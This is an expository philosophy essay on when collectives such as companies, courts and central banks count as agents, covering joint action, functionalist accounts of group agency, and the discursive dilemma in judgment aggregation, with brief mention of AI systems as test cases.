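# Criteria for mind and agency in collective entities, and whether AI systems meet them

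## What it means to call a group an agent

A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company, a church or a state, that is an agent in its own right and distinct from each of its members. An agent is anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Philosophers disagree about whether any group fits that description. "The central bank expects inflation to fall" is an ordinary sentence with the same grammar as "Anna expects her train to be late". The sentence about Anna is true because she is in a state that leads her to buy a coffee before she walks to the platform. The dispute is partly about what would make the sentence about the bank true in the same literal way.

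A statement that a bank expects something may only be shorthand for what all or most members of its rate-setting committee expect. On this deflationary reading, nothing other than the members has the expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry points out that if statements about groups were always summaries of this kind, there would be no reason to credit a group with a mind of its own.

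"The court held that the contract was void" describes a ruling that exists because the court issued it, not a tally of the judges' private opinions. In *Five elements of group agency*, the philosopher Pettit (2023) uses an idea from Thomas Hobbes to explain how this works. The members of a group authorise a voice, either one spokesperson or a procedure such as a vote, and go along with what it directs. When that voice states what the group believes or intends, the statement gives the group that attitude rather than describing one it already had. The members must then act in a way that is consistent with the statement. If a central bank published a forecast of falling inflation but set interest rates as though prices were about to soar, it is hard to see why anyone should call that forecast an expectation.

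### Five different claims

Someone who says that a company "decided" to close a factory may be making any of these claims, or several at once:

1. Its members acted jointly: they did something together, and not merely side by side.
2. The company is an agent, over and above the people in it.
3. It has a mind, with beliefs and aims that belong to it.
4. It is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness.
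5. It is a person, either in law, where it can own things and sue, or in morals, where it has a standing that others must respect.

Arguments about groups often infer one of these claims from another, but there are cases where one holds and another doesn't. A company's ability to sue doesn't show that it has intentions, and the fact that nobody can find its feelings doesn't show that it lacks intentions.

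### Two people and a table

When Anna and Ben carry a heavy table up a flight of stairs, they are doing one thing together, but their movements alone don't make it so. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered about a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and then a dance company that makes exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle attributed the difference to the participants' intentions.

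Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains joint action in terms of individuals' ordinary plans. His example is a trip to Boston, but his five conditions also fit the table. First, Anna and Ben each intend that the two of them carry it upstairs. "Carry" here leaves open whether they cooperate, since the definition would otherwise be circular. Second, each intends the other's intention to help bring this about. Bratman calls such intentions interlocking, and this condition excludes someone who intends to get a companion to Boston by putting them in the boot of the car. Third, each intends that their more detailed plans mesh, so that they do not head for different stairs, and that they respond to each other along the way. Fourth, each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does, in this case because neither can lift the table alone. Fifth, all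 this is more or less out in the open between them.

Anna and Ben can then coordinate by following the norms that govern any one person's plans: plans should be consistent, and people should work out in time how to achieve their goals. If Ben's grip slips, Anna has reason to lower her end, because her intention includes his part. Bratman proposes that the five conditions are sufficient for acting together, but leaves open whether they are necessary.

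One objection is that Anna cannot intend something that is partly Ben's to decide. Bratman replies that Ben's intention will last as long as Anna's, so she can be confident that they will get the table upstairs if she keeps intending it. One may wonder whether Anna is still acting with Ben if she treats his behavior as something to forecast. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a predictable act can still be voluntary, and Ben still has a say in what they do.

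Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts from what the participants owe each other. Suppose Anna and Ben are carrying a load together, and Ben sets down his end on the landing and says he is going home. Anna has the standing to demand that he pick it up again and to rebuke him for stopping, which a neighbour watching from a doorway does not obviously have. Ben should also have got her agreement before leaving, unless they had some special understanding. Gilbert explains both facts by a joint commitment. In the basic case, people make one by openly expressing their readiness for it, and no party can cancel it alone. For Anna and Ben, having a collective goal means being jointly committed to endorsing it "as a body", which roughly requires them to act and speak as a single endorser of the goal would.

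It follows that the collective goal need not be anyone's personal goal. Anna may hope that the table gets stuck, and Ben may be planning to complain about his knee, but getting it upstairs is still their collective goal. Gilbert counts this as a merit of the account. The account may be less convincing as an explanation of why groups achieve their goals, since two people who both mean to fail will probably fail. Gilbert holds, however, that the commitment gives each of them sufficient reason to keep lifting.

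The main dispute is whether the obligations are part of joint action or only often accompany it. Bratman imagines a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing, but who can still play together. He also argues that two raiders can plunder a village together although neither has an obligation to do his share. Gilbert replies that the obligations she has in mind are not moral ones, so the wickedness of the raid does not cancel them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two further objections: the ban on leaving without the others' consent seems too strong to many, and openly expressing readiness to one another already seems to be something people do together, which would make the account circular.

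### Why joint action is not yet agency

Anna and Ben have not become a third agent, whichever side of that argument is right. Bratman intends his account to show that acting together requires no fundamental break from the way one person plans over time. Gilbert moves further from the individual, because she holds that the commitment constrains the two "as one". Still, two people who emulate a single agent in pursuing one goal remain two people. Searle thought it absurd to suppose otherwise, because every joint action, such as two neighbours moving a table, would then create a new group mind.

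An example from Pettit shows what Anna and Ben lack. People on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can manage the rescue alone, so they form a human chain and pull the child out. This is joint action by any account. But nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the same people had been on a mountain path with the child stuck on a collapsing ledge. One could only guess what plan those particular individuals would have come up with, because they had a plan for this rescue but no plan for how to make other plans as a group.

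The same is true of Anna and Ben if the table won't fit around the landing. A removal firm carrying the same table differs because it has a dispatcher, a rule about damaged goods, and an aim that outlasts this job. There is therefore a fact, if a rough one, about what the firm would do if the table didn't fit, and there would still be one if Ben worked there and resigned. Gilbert's theory can partly accommodate this, since people can commit themselves in advance, within limits, to whatever a particular one of them decides. But in that case the standing arrangement for making decisions brings the group closer to agency, and a joint commitment to one goal can exist without such an arrangement.

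A person can arguably also belong to a group agent without taking part in joint action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics graduate student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student does the research, teaches, and hopes to pay a mortgage, but does not care about the race. If the United States is an agent with that aim, the student belongs to it without sharing the aim, whereas a participant in joint action is arguably committed to what the participants are doing. Pettit does require such members to acquiesce, which means knowingly playing their parts, even if unwillingly, like workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation.

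### Agents without minds, minds without experience

Whether a group can be an agent without having a mind depends on what "mind" means. Pettit's criteria for agency are undemanding. A robot that finds fallen bottles on a table and stands them up again meets them, but a sunflower that turns with the sun does not, because it copes with too little variation. An ant colony also qualifies. It pursues recognisable ends and keeps itself going through changes of nest site, food supply and enemies, even though each ant does its part more or less mechanically. If a mind is simply a set of states that function as beliefs and desires, the colony has a rudimentary one and the second and third claims are equivalent. But some philosophers think a mind is more than a convenient posit for predicting behaviour. They hold that a mind has a point of view and, if it is sophisticated enough, can take on commitments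 and obligations. By that standard, the colony looks like an agent without a mind, and a company with a board and a record of promises has a stronger claim to having one.

A company might be an agent and still feel nothing. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) accepts that corporations, courts and entire states are agents but tentatively argues that they lack phenomenal consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel had suggested that the United States as a whole is conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent*, a reply to List, defends the possibility of group consciousness, but it too treats experience as a further question that arises only if groups can be agents.

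A conscious group would not necessarily be a person. There is no undisputed case of a conscious group, so any example has to be hypothetical. If a beehive had experiences, it still could not make a promise or be held responsible for breaking one, and no court would hear its complaint. It might still matter morally, as a suffering animal does.

### Persons in law

Pettit distinguishes two senses of "person". In the functional sense, which he finds in Hobbes, a person is an agent that can present itself to others as something they can rely on, and can admit fault when it fails them. In the other sense, personhood is a moral status. He claims that group agents are persons in the functional sense and leaves aside whether they have the moral status.

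His argument for the functional claim relies on the authorised voice. A person who fails to do what they said they intended can plead that they misread their own mind. A company cannot use that excuse, because its statement created the intention rather than reporting evidence about its mind. If it stands to gain enough from being trusted, it can also stake its reputation on not changing its mind. Contract law, property law and the power to sue give these commitments a formal setting. Medieval thinkers already saw guilds, monastic orders and towns in this way.

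The law can also create a person that is hardly an agent. A shelf company, registered so that someone can later buy it ready-made, is a legal person from its first day. It can own property and enter contracts although it has no staff or business and has made no decisions beyond the paperwork. By contrast, an unincorporated chess club with a committee, a treasurer and settled rules may run for decades, in many countries without legal personality. One can learn from the company register whom to sue, but not whether a company believes or wants anything. Moral status is a separate matter, and List thinks the absence of consciousness in group agents bears on it.

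### Four further demands

If joint action is not enough to make an organised group an agent, and legal status is irrelevant, the group must meet some further requirement. Four such requirements recur in the work of different authors, mostly in separate debates, and no one combines all four into a single theory.

An entity has unity when its beliefs, goals and actions fit together as those of one rational point of view. Philosophers who explain agency through rationality, including Carol Rovane and Pettit, require agents to have it. Pettit holds that majority voting can produce irrational attitudes that could not guide any agent.

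Continuity requires that an entity persist while its parts or members change, as a court outlasts its judges. It matters most to theorists who take living organisms as their model, though Pettit also wants a group's way of revising its attitudes to withstand changes in membership.

The embodiment condition requires an agent to have a body, or at least a boundary that it maintains itself, as a cell maintains its membrane. This condition comes from the same biologically minded theorists, who see an agent primarily as something that keeps itself going.

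The single-stream condition requires a system to have one integrated course of processing, or one subject of experience, rather than many side by side. Theorists of consciousness use this condition, especially those who, like List, draw on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's information forms one whole.

On the functional account, anything with states that play the roles of belief, desire and action is an agent, whatever it is made of. A defender of this account will accept that an agent needs some unity, but will ask why the other requirements should matter. Part of the answer is that the requirements bear on different claims. Whether a company has a single stream of experience is relevant to whether it is conscious, but perhaps not to whether it is an agent.

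Five kinds of entity make good test cases because each is strong on some of these conditions and doubtful on others. A company keeps its aims while its staff turns over. A court reaches one judgment from the votes of several judges, who may disagree about the reasons. A central bank publishes forecasts and sets interest rates accordingly. A single AI system may be one trained network running thousands of separate conversations at once, so it is unclear even which thing would be the agent. A group of AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks with some independence, can pass messages and divide up the labour, but it is not obvious whether such a group is more like the removal firm or the rescuers on the beach.

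## The view that an agent is whatever functions as one

Christian List and Philip Pettit give the functional account of agency a precise form. As List sets them out in *Group Responsibility* (2019), the conditions for being an agent are these:

1. The entity has representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are.
2. It has motivational states, which encode its goals, or how it would like things to be.
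3. It can act on its surroundings in a way that systematically involves those states. It responds to information, and it pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List deliberately left groups out of them. If he had defined group agency directly, by saying how people must act together to form an agent, it would be unclear what companies have in common with people, animals or robots.

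On this functional account, a belief is whatever changes in response to incoming information and, together with the entity's goals, guides what the entity does. When Anna expects her train to be late, some state of her brain plays this role. A company has no brain, so a defender of the account needs to say what plays the role instead.

### How a company closes a product line

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer's planning department forecasts that sales of children's bicycles will fall by a tenth next year. The board adopts the forecast, and two months later it votes to stop making children's bicycles.

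The company believes that sales will fall. This belief consists of the forecast document together with the way the staff treat it. The purchasing manager orders fewer small tyres, the warehouse manager gives up some space, and the planners change the figure when new orders come in from the shops. If someone filed the forecast and nobody opened it again, the document alone wouldn't amount to a belief. The finance director may privately think the forecast too gloomy, but as long as she bases the budget on it, the company still expects sales to fall.

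The company's goal is for every product line to earn eight per cent on the money invested in it. That goal consists of a sentence in a strategy paper, a spreadsheet that flags weak product lines, a bonus scheme, and the board's habit of asking about whatever the spreadsheet flags. A poster in the lobby about bringing joy to children does not express a goal of the company if no decision ever depends on it.

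The board puts the forecast and the target together and concludes that the line must close. The plant manager then gives the workers notice, and the purchasing manager cancels the tyre order. Employees make every physical movement, but on this account the closure is still the company's action, because the forecast and the target controlled what the employees did. If the forecast had shown growth, the same procedure would have kept the line open. Suppose instead that the chairman wanted the site for a friend and would have closed the line whatever the figures showed. His wish, rather than the forecast and the target, would then explain the closure.

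### French's organisation chart

Peter French had given an earlier account of how the acts of individuals become the acts of a company. He devoted a chapter of *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) to what he called the corporate internal decision structure, which has two parts. One is an organisation chart of the company's positions and levels of authority. The other is a set of rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as who has to vote on what, and others come from the company's established policies.

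French used an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description under which the person did it intentionally. The same event can have many descriptions. French imagined three executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. If they hold the right positions, follow the procedure and act in line with company policy, the company's decision structure lets us redescribe their vote as Gulf Oil joining the cartel for reasons of its own. Those reasons can differ from the executives' reasons. If one executive had taken a bribe, he would have voted yes for the money, but the company's reason could still be the price of uranium.

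French concluded that corporations are moral persons, which is a much stronger claim than saying they are agents. In a dissertation on French's view, Axeman raised the possibility that people who condemn a corporation are only trying to get it to accept that it caused the harm and should pay for it, and are not treating it as a moral person.

Critics such as John Danley also objected that companies don't make decisions the way their organizational charts suggest. A vice-president may have no influence, while a long-serving secretary may decide much of what reaches the board. This is a problem for French to the extent that he relies on the official structure. It is less of a problem for List and Pettit, because their conditions concern whatever actually directs the company, whether or not it is written down. French's structure is best seen as one common way of meeting those conditions.

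### The argument from explanation

A sceptic could accept everything above about the bicycle company and say that it is a story about managers. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took the deflationary reading of all such talk: when people say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. List thinks Quinton may well be right about the working class, which is too loosely organised to be an agent. For firms and states, List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, offers an argument with two premises:

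- **Premise 1:** One has to ascribe agency to certain organised groups in order to explain what they do.
- **Premise 2:** If one has to ascribe a property to something in order to explain what it does, that is a provisional justification for thinking that it really has the property.
- **Conclusion:** There is a provisional justification for thinking that these groups really are agents.

The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about its premises. List supports the claim about explanation by pointing to the social sciences. Economists model firms as pursuing profit according to the firms' beliefs about their markets. One school of international relations treats states the same way, and game theorists modelled the Cold War as a contest between two rational players. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economists' picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than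 any human does.

One might still be able to explain the same behaviour member by member, by describing what each director of the bicycle company believed and wanted, how each voted, and what each employee did afterwards. List does not deny that what the members do, within the group's structure, determines what the group does. This relation is called supervenience, meaning that the facts about the group cannot differ unless the facts about its members do. But this kind of explanation can leave out the important fact that the company would probably have closed the line even if three of the directors had been replaced that summer, because the new directors would have had the same forecast and the same target.

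It is also hard to explain a company's decision member by member without referring to its organisation. The philosopher Virginia Held pointed out in 1970 that one can represent a random collection of people by listing its members, whereas a description of an organised group has to include how its members decide. Twelve directors' opinions don't explain a plant closure until one adds that seven votes are enough, that the chair can't veto the result, and that the plant manager will do what the board resolves. With those additions, the explanation includes most of what French and List meant by the company's capacity to decide. The rules may themselves be only facts about what individuals expect of one another, but that concerns what the company's decision-making consists of, and one can accept it and still hold that the company makes decisions.

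The premise looks weaker where the group doesn't behave like a single agent. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, is the classic source of such cases. If the Soviet Union was a single strategist, one can suggest reasons why it secretly sent missiles to Cuba, but it is much harder to see why it left the launch sites without camouflage, so that American spy planes could recognise them. Allison's explanation was that the crews followed routine and built the sites as they did at home. The case shows that crediting a state with beliefs and goals explains only some of what it does. The same is true of people, who sometimes drive to their old office out of habit on the first day of a new job. The case doesn't favour explaining a state's behaviour member by member, though, since a routine belongs to an organisation too. List describes the first premise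 as partly empirical, and one probably has to settle it organisation by organisation.

The second premise comes from a general view in the philosophy of science that the best guide to what exists is what the best scientific theories cannot do without. People believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they can't explain the behaviour of falling or charged objects otherwise. List thinks the same reasoning applies to group agency. The justification is provisional, since there may be special reasons to doubt a theory, and scientists may replace it.

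Physicists also use things that nobody believes exist, such as frictionless planes. Some economists have defended the theory of the firm without believing that it literally describes firms. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that one can predict where the leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as it can. Leaves don't try to do anything, but Friedman didn't think this counted against the supposition. He gave a similar defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. If the economists who use a theory treat its agents as a convenience, it seems odd for a philosopher to infer from the theory's success that the agents are real.

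List can reply that usefulness is not the same as indispensability. A botanist loses nothing by dropping the talk of trying and explaining the leaves by how light affects growth. It is less clear that an economist could drop all talk of what firms want and expect. A more direct answer, which doesn't depend on economic theory, is to look inside the bicycle company for the forecast, the target and the procedure that connects them to action. Finding these seems to be better evidence than the success of a model that treats every firm as a perfect maximiser. List himself calls explanations that treat states and firms as rational players somewhat simplistic.

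### Dennett, Tollefsen and what prediction shows

On Daniel Dennett's view, one can decide whether a company is an agent without examining its internal workings. He called the strategy of predicting a thing by crediting it with beliefs and desires the intentional stance. To use it, one works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act rationally on both. For a volcano or the solar system, one can instead use the physical stance, predicting the thing from its material make-up and the laws of nature. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system, and no further fact is needed to make it one. This position is a form of interpretationism, the view that to be an agent is to be well explained and predicted as one.

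Dennett denied that interpretationism makes agency depend on who is watching. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body as he places an order for shares. They would still miss that he could have placed the same order by telephone, in writing or with a nod, with the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, and seeing it requires thinking about beliefs and desires.

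Deborah Tollefsen's 2002 paper *Organizations as True Believers* applied this approach to organisations. People constantly take the intentional stance towards organisations, with a good deal of success. An airline's managers may predict that a rival will match their fares because it wants to keep its passengers and believes they will otherwise switch. They can do this without knowing who sets the rival's prices. If being predictable in this way is enough for a person to have beliefs, it is difficult to see how an interpretationist could deny that the rival airline has them. The airline's lack of a brain would be irrelevant, since people predict each other's actions without examining brains.

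List agrees with Tollefsen about which organisations are agents but disagrees about why. He holds that agency consists in meeting the three conditions. Being easy to interpret as an agent is, in his view, good evidence that something meets them, much as a high temperature is evidence of an infection.

List says the two views give the same verdict on most companies. The difference between them matters more when an entity's behaviour suggests agency but its inner workings do not. For example, a retired founder might dictate a company's every letter, order and price by phoning a clerk each morning. From outside, one might predict the company very well by treating it as an agent. List, as a realist about the three conditions, can say that the beliefs and goals controlling its behaviour are in the founder. An interpretationist can reach the same conclusion, but only by finding some prediction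 that works better when the founder is treated as the agent. There probably is one, because if the founder changes his mind before the call, the company will change course that morning even though no new information has reached its files.

### Telling group agents from pretenders

*How to Tell if a Group is an Agent* (Pettit 2014) addresses the practical problem of identifying group agents. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency that also serve as signs of it: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the members' acquiescence, an authorised voice, work on constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

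A residents' association that campaigns for a new supermarket may be the creation of the supermarket's publicity department. Such an association has a name, a website and a spokesperson, but if the council offered a different site, it could not respond until the publicity department decided what it should say. The residents on its mailing list have not knowingly gone along with anything, and they never authorised the spokesperson. If the association promised to pay for a playground, nobody could hold it to the promise once the supermarket had opened.

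Constructing a voice takes more work than authorising one. A real association that called for less traffic in March and a larger car park in June would have to notice the conflict and give something up. Voting doesn't automatically resolve such conflicts, because members whose own views are consistent can produce inconsistent majority decisions (the discursive dilemma). The publicity department can easily keep its invented association consistent, so a consistent voice is weak evidence of agency unless one also knows who is keeping it consistent.

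Of the five signs, only flexible pursuit of a purpose makes something an agent. The other four concern how groups of people manage to pursue a purpose flexibly, and what more they can do once they do. Pettit counts an ant colony as an agent, for example, even though ants neither authorise a spokesperson nor make promises.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could start. Pettit thinks that people form a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But it seems that only a group that is already an agent could undertake this. A possible reply is that the founders do it jointly, as individuals, the way Anna and Ben carry a table. They agree on a procedure, and the group's first act is the first decision the procedure produces. This reply works if joint action doesn't require a group agent, and Bratman and List both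 hold that it doesn't.

### Thermostats and markets

Critics can object that the functional account counts far too many things as agents. A thermostat has a state that represents the temperature of the room, another that represents the target temperature, and a way of turning on the heating when the two differ. List accepts that one can interpret a thermostat as meeting his conditions, but replies that agents range from the very basic to the extremely complex. Very little follows from being a very basic agent. For example, a thermostat can't judge that an action is wrong, and List thinks that nothing can be responsible for what it does without that ability.

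This reply is hard to reconcile with his argument from explanation. A heating engineer can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning beliefs, so the argument gives no reason to think the thermostat is really an agent, even though the thermostat seems to meet the definition. Pettit's standard is stricter, and a thermostat presumably fails it for the same reason the sunflower does.

Dennett thought the difference between a thermostat and a person was one of degree. One can say a simple thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, and nothing in it would settle which of the two its "belief" was about. If it is given more ways of sensing and warming the room, fewer interpretations fit. He also considered a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. The prediction that it will stay there always comes true, but everyone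 already knew that it would, so the intentional stance adds nothing.

Markets are a harder case, since people say that "the market expects a rate cut", and prices respond to information. List's point about strikes also applies to markets. Strikers' actions have a combined effect, but the agents are still the workers. Economists likewise explain a price by what buyers and sellers want, and don't need to suppose that the market wants anything. A market also has nothing comparable to the bicycle company's target, which the board consults and can revise. This reply requires defenders of group agency to show that economists can't explain firms entirely by the bargains among their managers, workers and investors. If economists could, List's argument would no longer support the agency of firms either.

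### Neither a body nor a single stream

List's conditions require an agent to affect its surroundings, but it doesn't need a body of its own to do so. The bicycle company acts through its employees, who can leave to work for a competitor. List distinguishes three kinds of "hardware" that can support agency: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in groups. For List, agency depends on whether the hardware supports states with the right functions, which is also why List extends the account to AI systems.

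The conditions also don't require everything to happen in one place or one sequence. The company's planners can revise the forecast while its lawyers negotiate a lease, and neither department needs to know what the other is doing. Members can even disagree about what the company should aim for. According to List, this doesn't count against the company's agency as long as one still needs to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall.

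It also doesn't matter that the company's parts are agents. List asks us to imagine that another agent took over the work of a person's cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. If the person then crossed the road, it would still be the person who crossed it. The conditions concern what states do, not what it is like to have them, so they don't require a single subject of experience, or any experience at all.

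The parts can act independently only up to a point. If the bicycle company's sales department planned for growth while its factory planned for closure, and no procedure reconciled the two plans, no single set of beliefs and goals would explain what the company did.

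## The view that an agent must be rationally unified

If a bicycle company's sales department plans for growth while its factory plans for closure, the two departments could probably solve the problem by talking. But a group can also contradict itself when all its members sit in one room, hear the same evidence and reason without mistakes. If an agent must have a single rational point of view, and ordinary ways of making group decisions destroy that unity, many organised groups may not be agents.

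### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, studied appeal courts that have to settle two or more issues in order to decide a case. In their standard example, three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. The judges' opinions are as follows:

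| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 2 thinks that the parties never made a valid contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached such a contract.

Every judge applies the law correctly. But if the court answers each question by majority vote, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. No judge believes this combination, and the law rules it out. This happens because different pairs of judges form the majorities on contract and breach. Judges 1 and 3 see a contract, Judges 2 and 3 see a breach, and only Judge 3 sees both.

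Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. They were concerned that the verdict depends on how the court counts its votes. The defendant loses if the court counts votes on each issue and then applies the law, but wins if it counts votes on liability. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argued more generally that any group that has to make connected judgments may need to choose between following its members on every question and being consistent. They called this the discursive dilemma.

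A majority of a group can accept each premise for a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the purchase.

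The votes don't have to take place on the same day, either. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it rules out borrowing, its earlier votes more or less commit it to those cuts, but there may be no majority for them.

### The impossibility theorem

One might hope to avoid the problem by requiring two thirds of the votes instead of a simple majority, or by finding some cleverer rule. List and Pettit proved that a large class of such rules must fail. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, such as "there was a contract" and "there was a breach", along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. They assume that each member's judgments are rational in three respects, and ask whether the group's can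 be too:

- **Completeness:** for every proposition under consideration, one accepts either it or its negation.
- **Consistency:** one never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- **Deductive closure:** one accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from others one accepts.

An aggregation procedure is a rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's. List and Pettit place three conditions on it:

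- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member is rational in the sense above.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

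The theorem is that no procedure meets these conditions and always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the procedure can depend only on the number of people who accept a proposition. In the contract case, two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a contract and a breach. The procedure must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the court to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. That implies that there was a contract, which the court has rejected.

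This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so changing the threshold can't help. It extends to any larger odd number of judges, because the three totals stay equal if judges are added in pairs, with one accepting both the contract and the breach and the other rejecting both. With an even number of judges, the problem arises when half of them accept that there was both a contract and a breach and half deny it. The procedure must then accept both the claim and its denial, which makes the court inconsistent, or accept neither, which makes it incomplete.

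List and Pettit admit that real people seldom have complete and consistent judgments. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because a procedure that fails when every member is perfectly rational will still fail when some are not. Systematicity is easier to question. A lawyer would say that liability depends on contract and breach, so it is strange to insist that a court settle all three questions in the same way. List and Pettit themselves call the condition demanding, and the most familiar solutions to the dilemma drop it.

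### What each way out gives up

A group can avoid the problem if its members can be arranged in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand to one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the group exactly the judgments of the person in the middle, which are consistent. The three judges can't be arranged like this, since each of them is alone on one of the questions and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. Discussion sometimes brings people's views closer to this kind of order, but a court has to rule even when it doesn't.

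Giving one judge the final word also removes the inconsistency, but it gives up anonymity. Alternatively, the court could give up completeness and accept only what a large enough share of its members accept. List showed that with three questions, any share above two thirds guarantees consistency. For three judges this means unanimity, so in the contract case the court would have no opinion on any of the three questions.

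The court can **vote only on the premises**, contract and breach, and derive liability from the results under the law. The defendant then loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. This procedure gives up systematicity, because the judges' opinions on liability no longer count directly, but it gives the court reasons that support its verdict. Pettit favoured this approach for democratic politics. Kornhauser and Sager report him as arguing that a community may impose something on its members only if it has committed itself to principles that require it and the members have had a chance to contest those principles.

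But it isn't always clear which propositions are the premises. The law specifies them for the judges, but no rule requires the three workers to derive their decision from their views about danger, effectiveness and cost. If a worker is certain that giving up the pay rise would be a mistake, she could treat this as a reason to doubt that the danger is serious. List and Pettit accept that people will often disagree about which propositions to start from.

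People can also give premises too much weight when they are unsure of them. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that there was a contract and, on independent grounds, 60 per cent sure that there was a breach should be only 36 per cent sure of both. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give a similar example of three policymakers considering a drastic cut in car emissions. All three agree that the cut is justified only if dangerous warming is coming and no new technology will prevent it. One accepts both claims but is barely convinced of either. The other two each reject a different claim and are almost certain it is false. A vote on the premises approves the cut, even though the group's combined assessment of the evidence is strongly against it. If their levels of confidence were different, the premises would be the better guide, and Kornhauser and Sager oppose any general rule.

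In a case like the judges', the two methods also lead to predictably different mistakes. If a majority of consistent judges think the defendant is liable, that majority accepts both premises. A vote on the premises therefore goes against the defendant whenever a vote on liability would, and in some other cases too. As a result, it clears fewer defendants who are liable and condemns more who aren't.

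If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. Judge 1 thinks there was no breach and Judge 2 thinks there was no contract, and each rejects the other's reason. The court has a verdict but no view on whether there was a contract or a breach, so its judgments are incomplete.

Sometimes a group can safely agree on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it. Three friends choosing a restaurant needn't agree on whether good food matters more than a short walk. Kornhauser and Sager argue that groups can usually ignore reasons when combining preferences, and that even on moral questions people may be surest of the conclusion. They imagine a community deciding whether to relax its abortion law. A third of the members oppose any change, a third support it for the sake of equality between the sexes, and a third support it for the sake of personal autonomy. Neither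 principle has majority support, but two thirds of the members think the existing law is unjust, and they may be more confident of this than of either principle.

A group with lasting purposes finds it harder to ignore its reasons, because the conclusion of one decision can be a premise of the next. A party that votes only on the question at hand will still have to reconcile its tax cut with its defence budget later. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma and must resolve it by making its judgments rational as a whole.

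Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges who run into the paradox should hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as how serious the consequences are and whether the verdict matters more than the reasons for it. This at least makes the choice deliberate. But a judge who can see which verdict each method leads to may vote for the method that gives the verdict they want. In the contract case, Judges 1 and 2 could secure the result they prefer by choosing, in the metavote, to vote on liability.

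**A straw vote followed by revision.** Pettit suggests treating each vote as provisional. The procedure has five steps:

1. The members vote on an issue.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it for the time being.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that can't all stand.
5. They discuss which of these to reject.

The judges would vote that there was a contract, that it was breached, and that the defendant is not liable. They would then notice that these votes conflict and reopen the discussion. They might find the defendant liable, or change their minds about the contract or the breach.

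Unlike a rule that always favours premises, this procedure lets the court abandon whichever claim looks weakest. It too gives up systematicity, since the court must reject some proposition that had a majority. The initial votes don't determine which one, so two courts with identical straw votes could reach opposite verdicts. Pettit accepts that a group whose members all refuse to change their positions would fail as an agent and might have to dissolve.

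He mentions several variations. In one, a committee lists the consistent combinations of judgments and the members choose among them. The contract case has four such combinations, but if each judge votes for the one he or she believes, three combinations get one vote each and the court still has no decision.

### A judgment that most members reject

A court that always votes on the premises finds the defendant liable in the contract case. Now suppose that Judge 1 agrees with Judge 2 about everything, so both think there was no contract but that the conduct would have breached one. Each judge's view on liability is the same as before (no, no, yes), but the court now finds by two votes to one that there was no contract, and the defendant wins. Someone who knew only each judge's view on liability couldn't have predicted either verdict.

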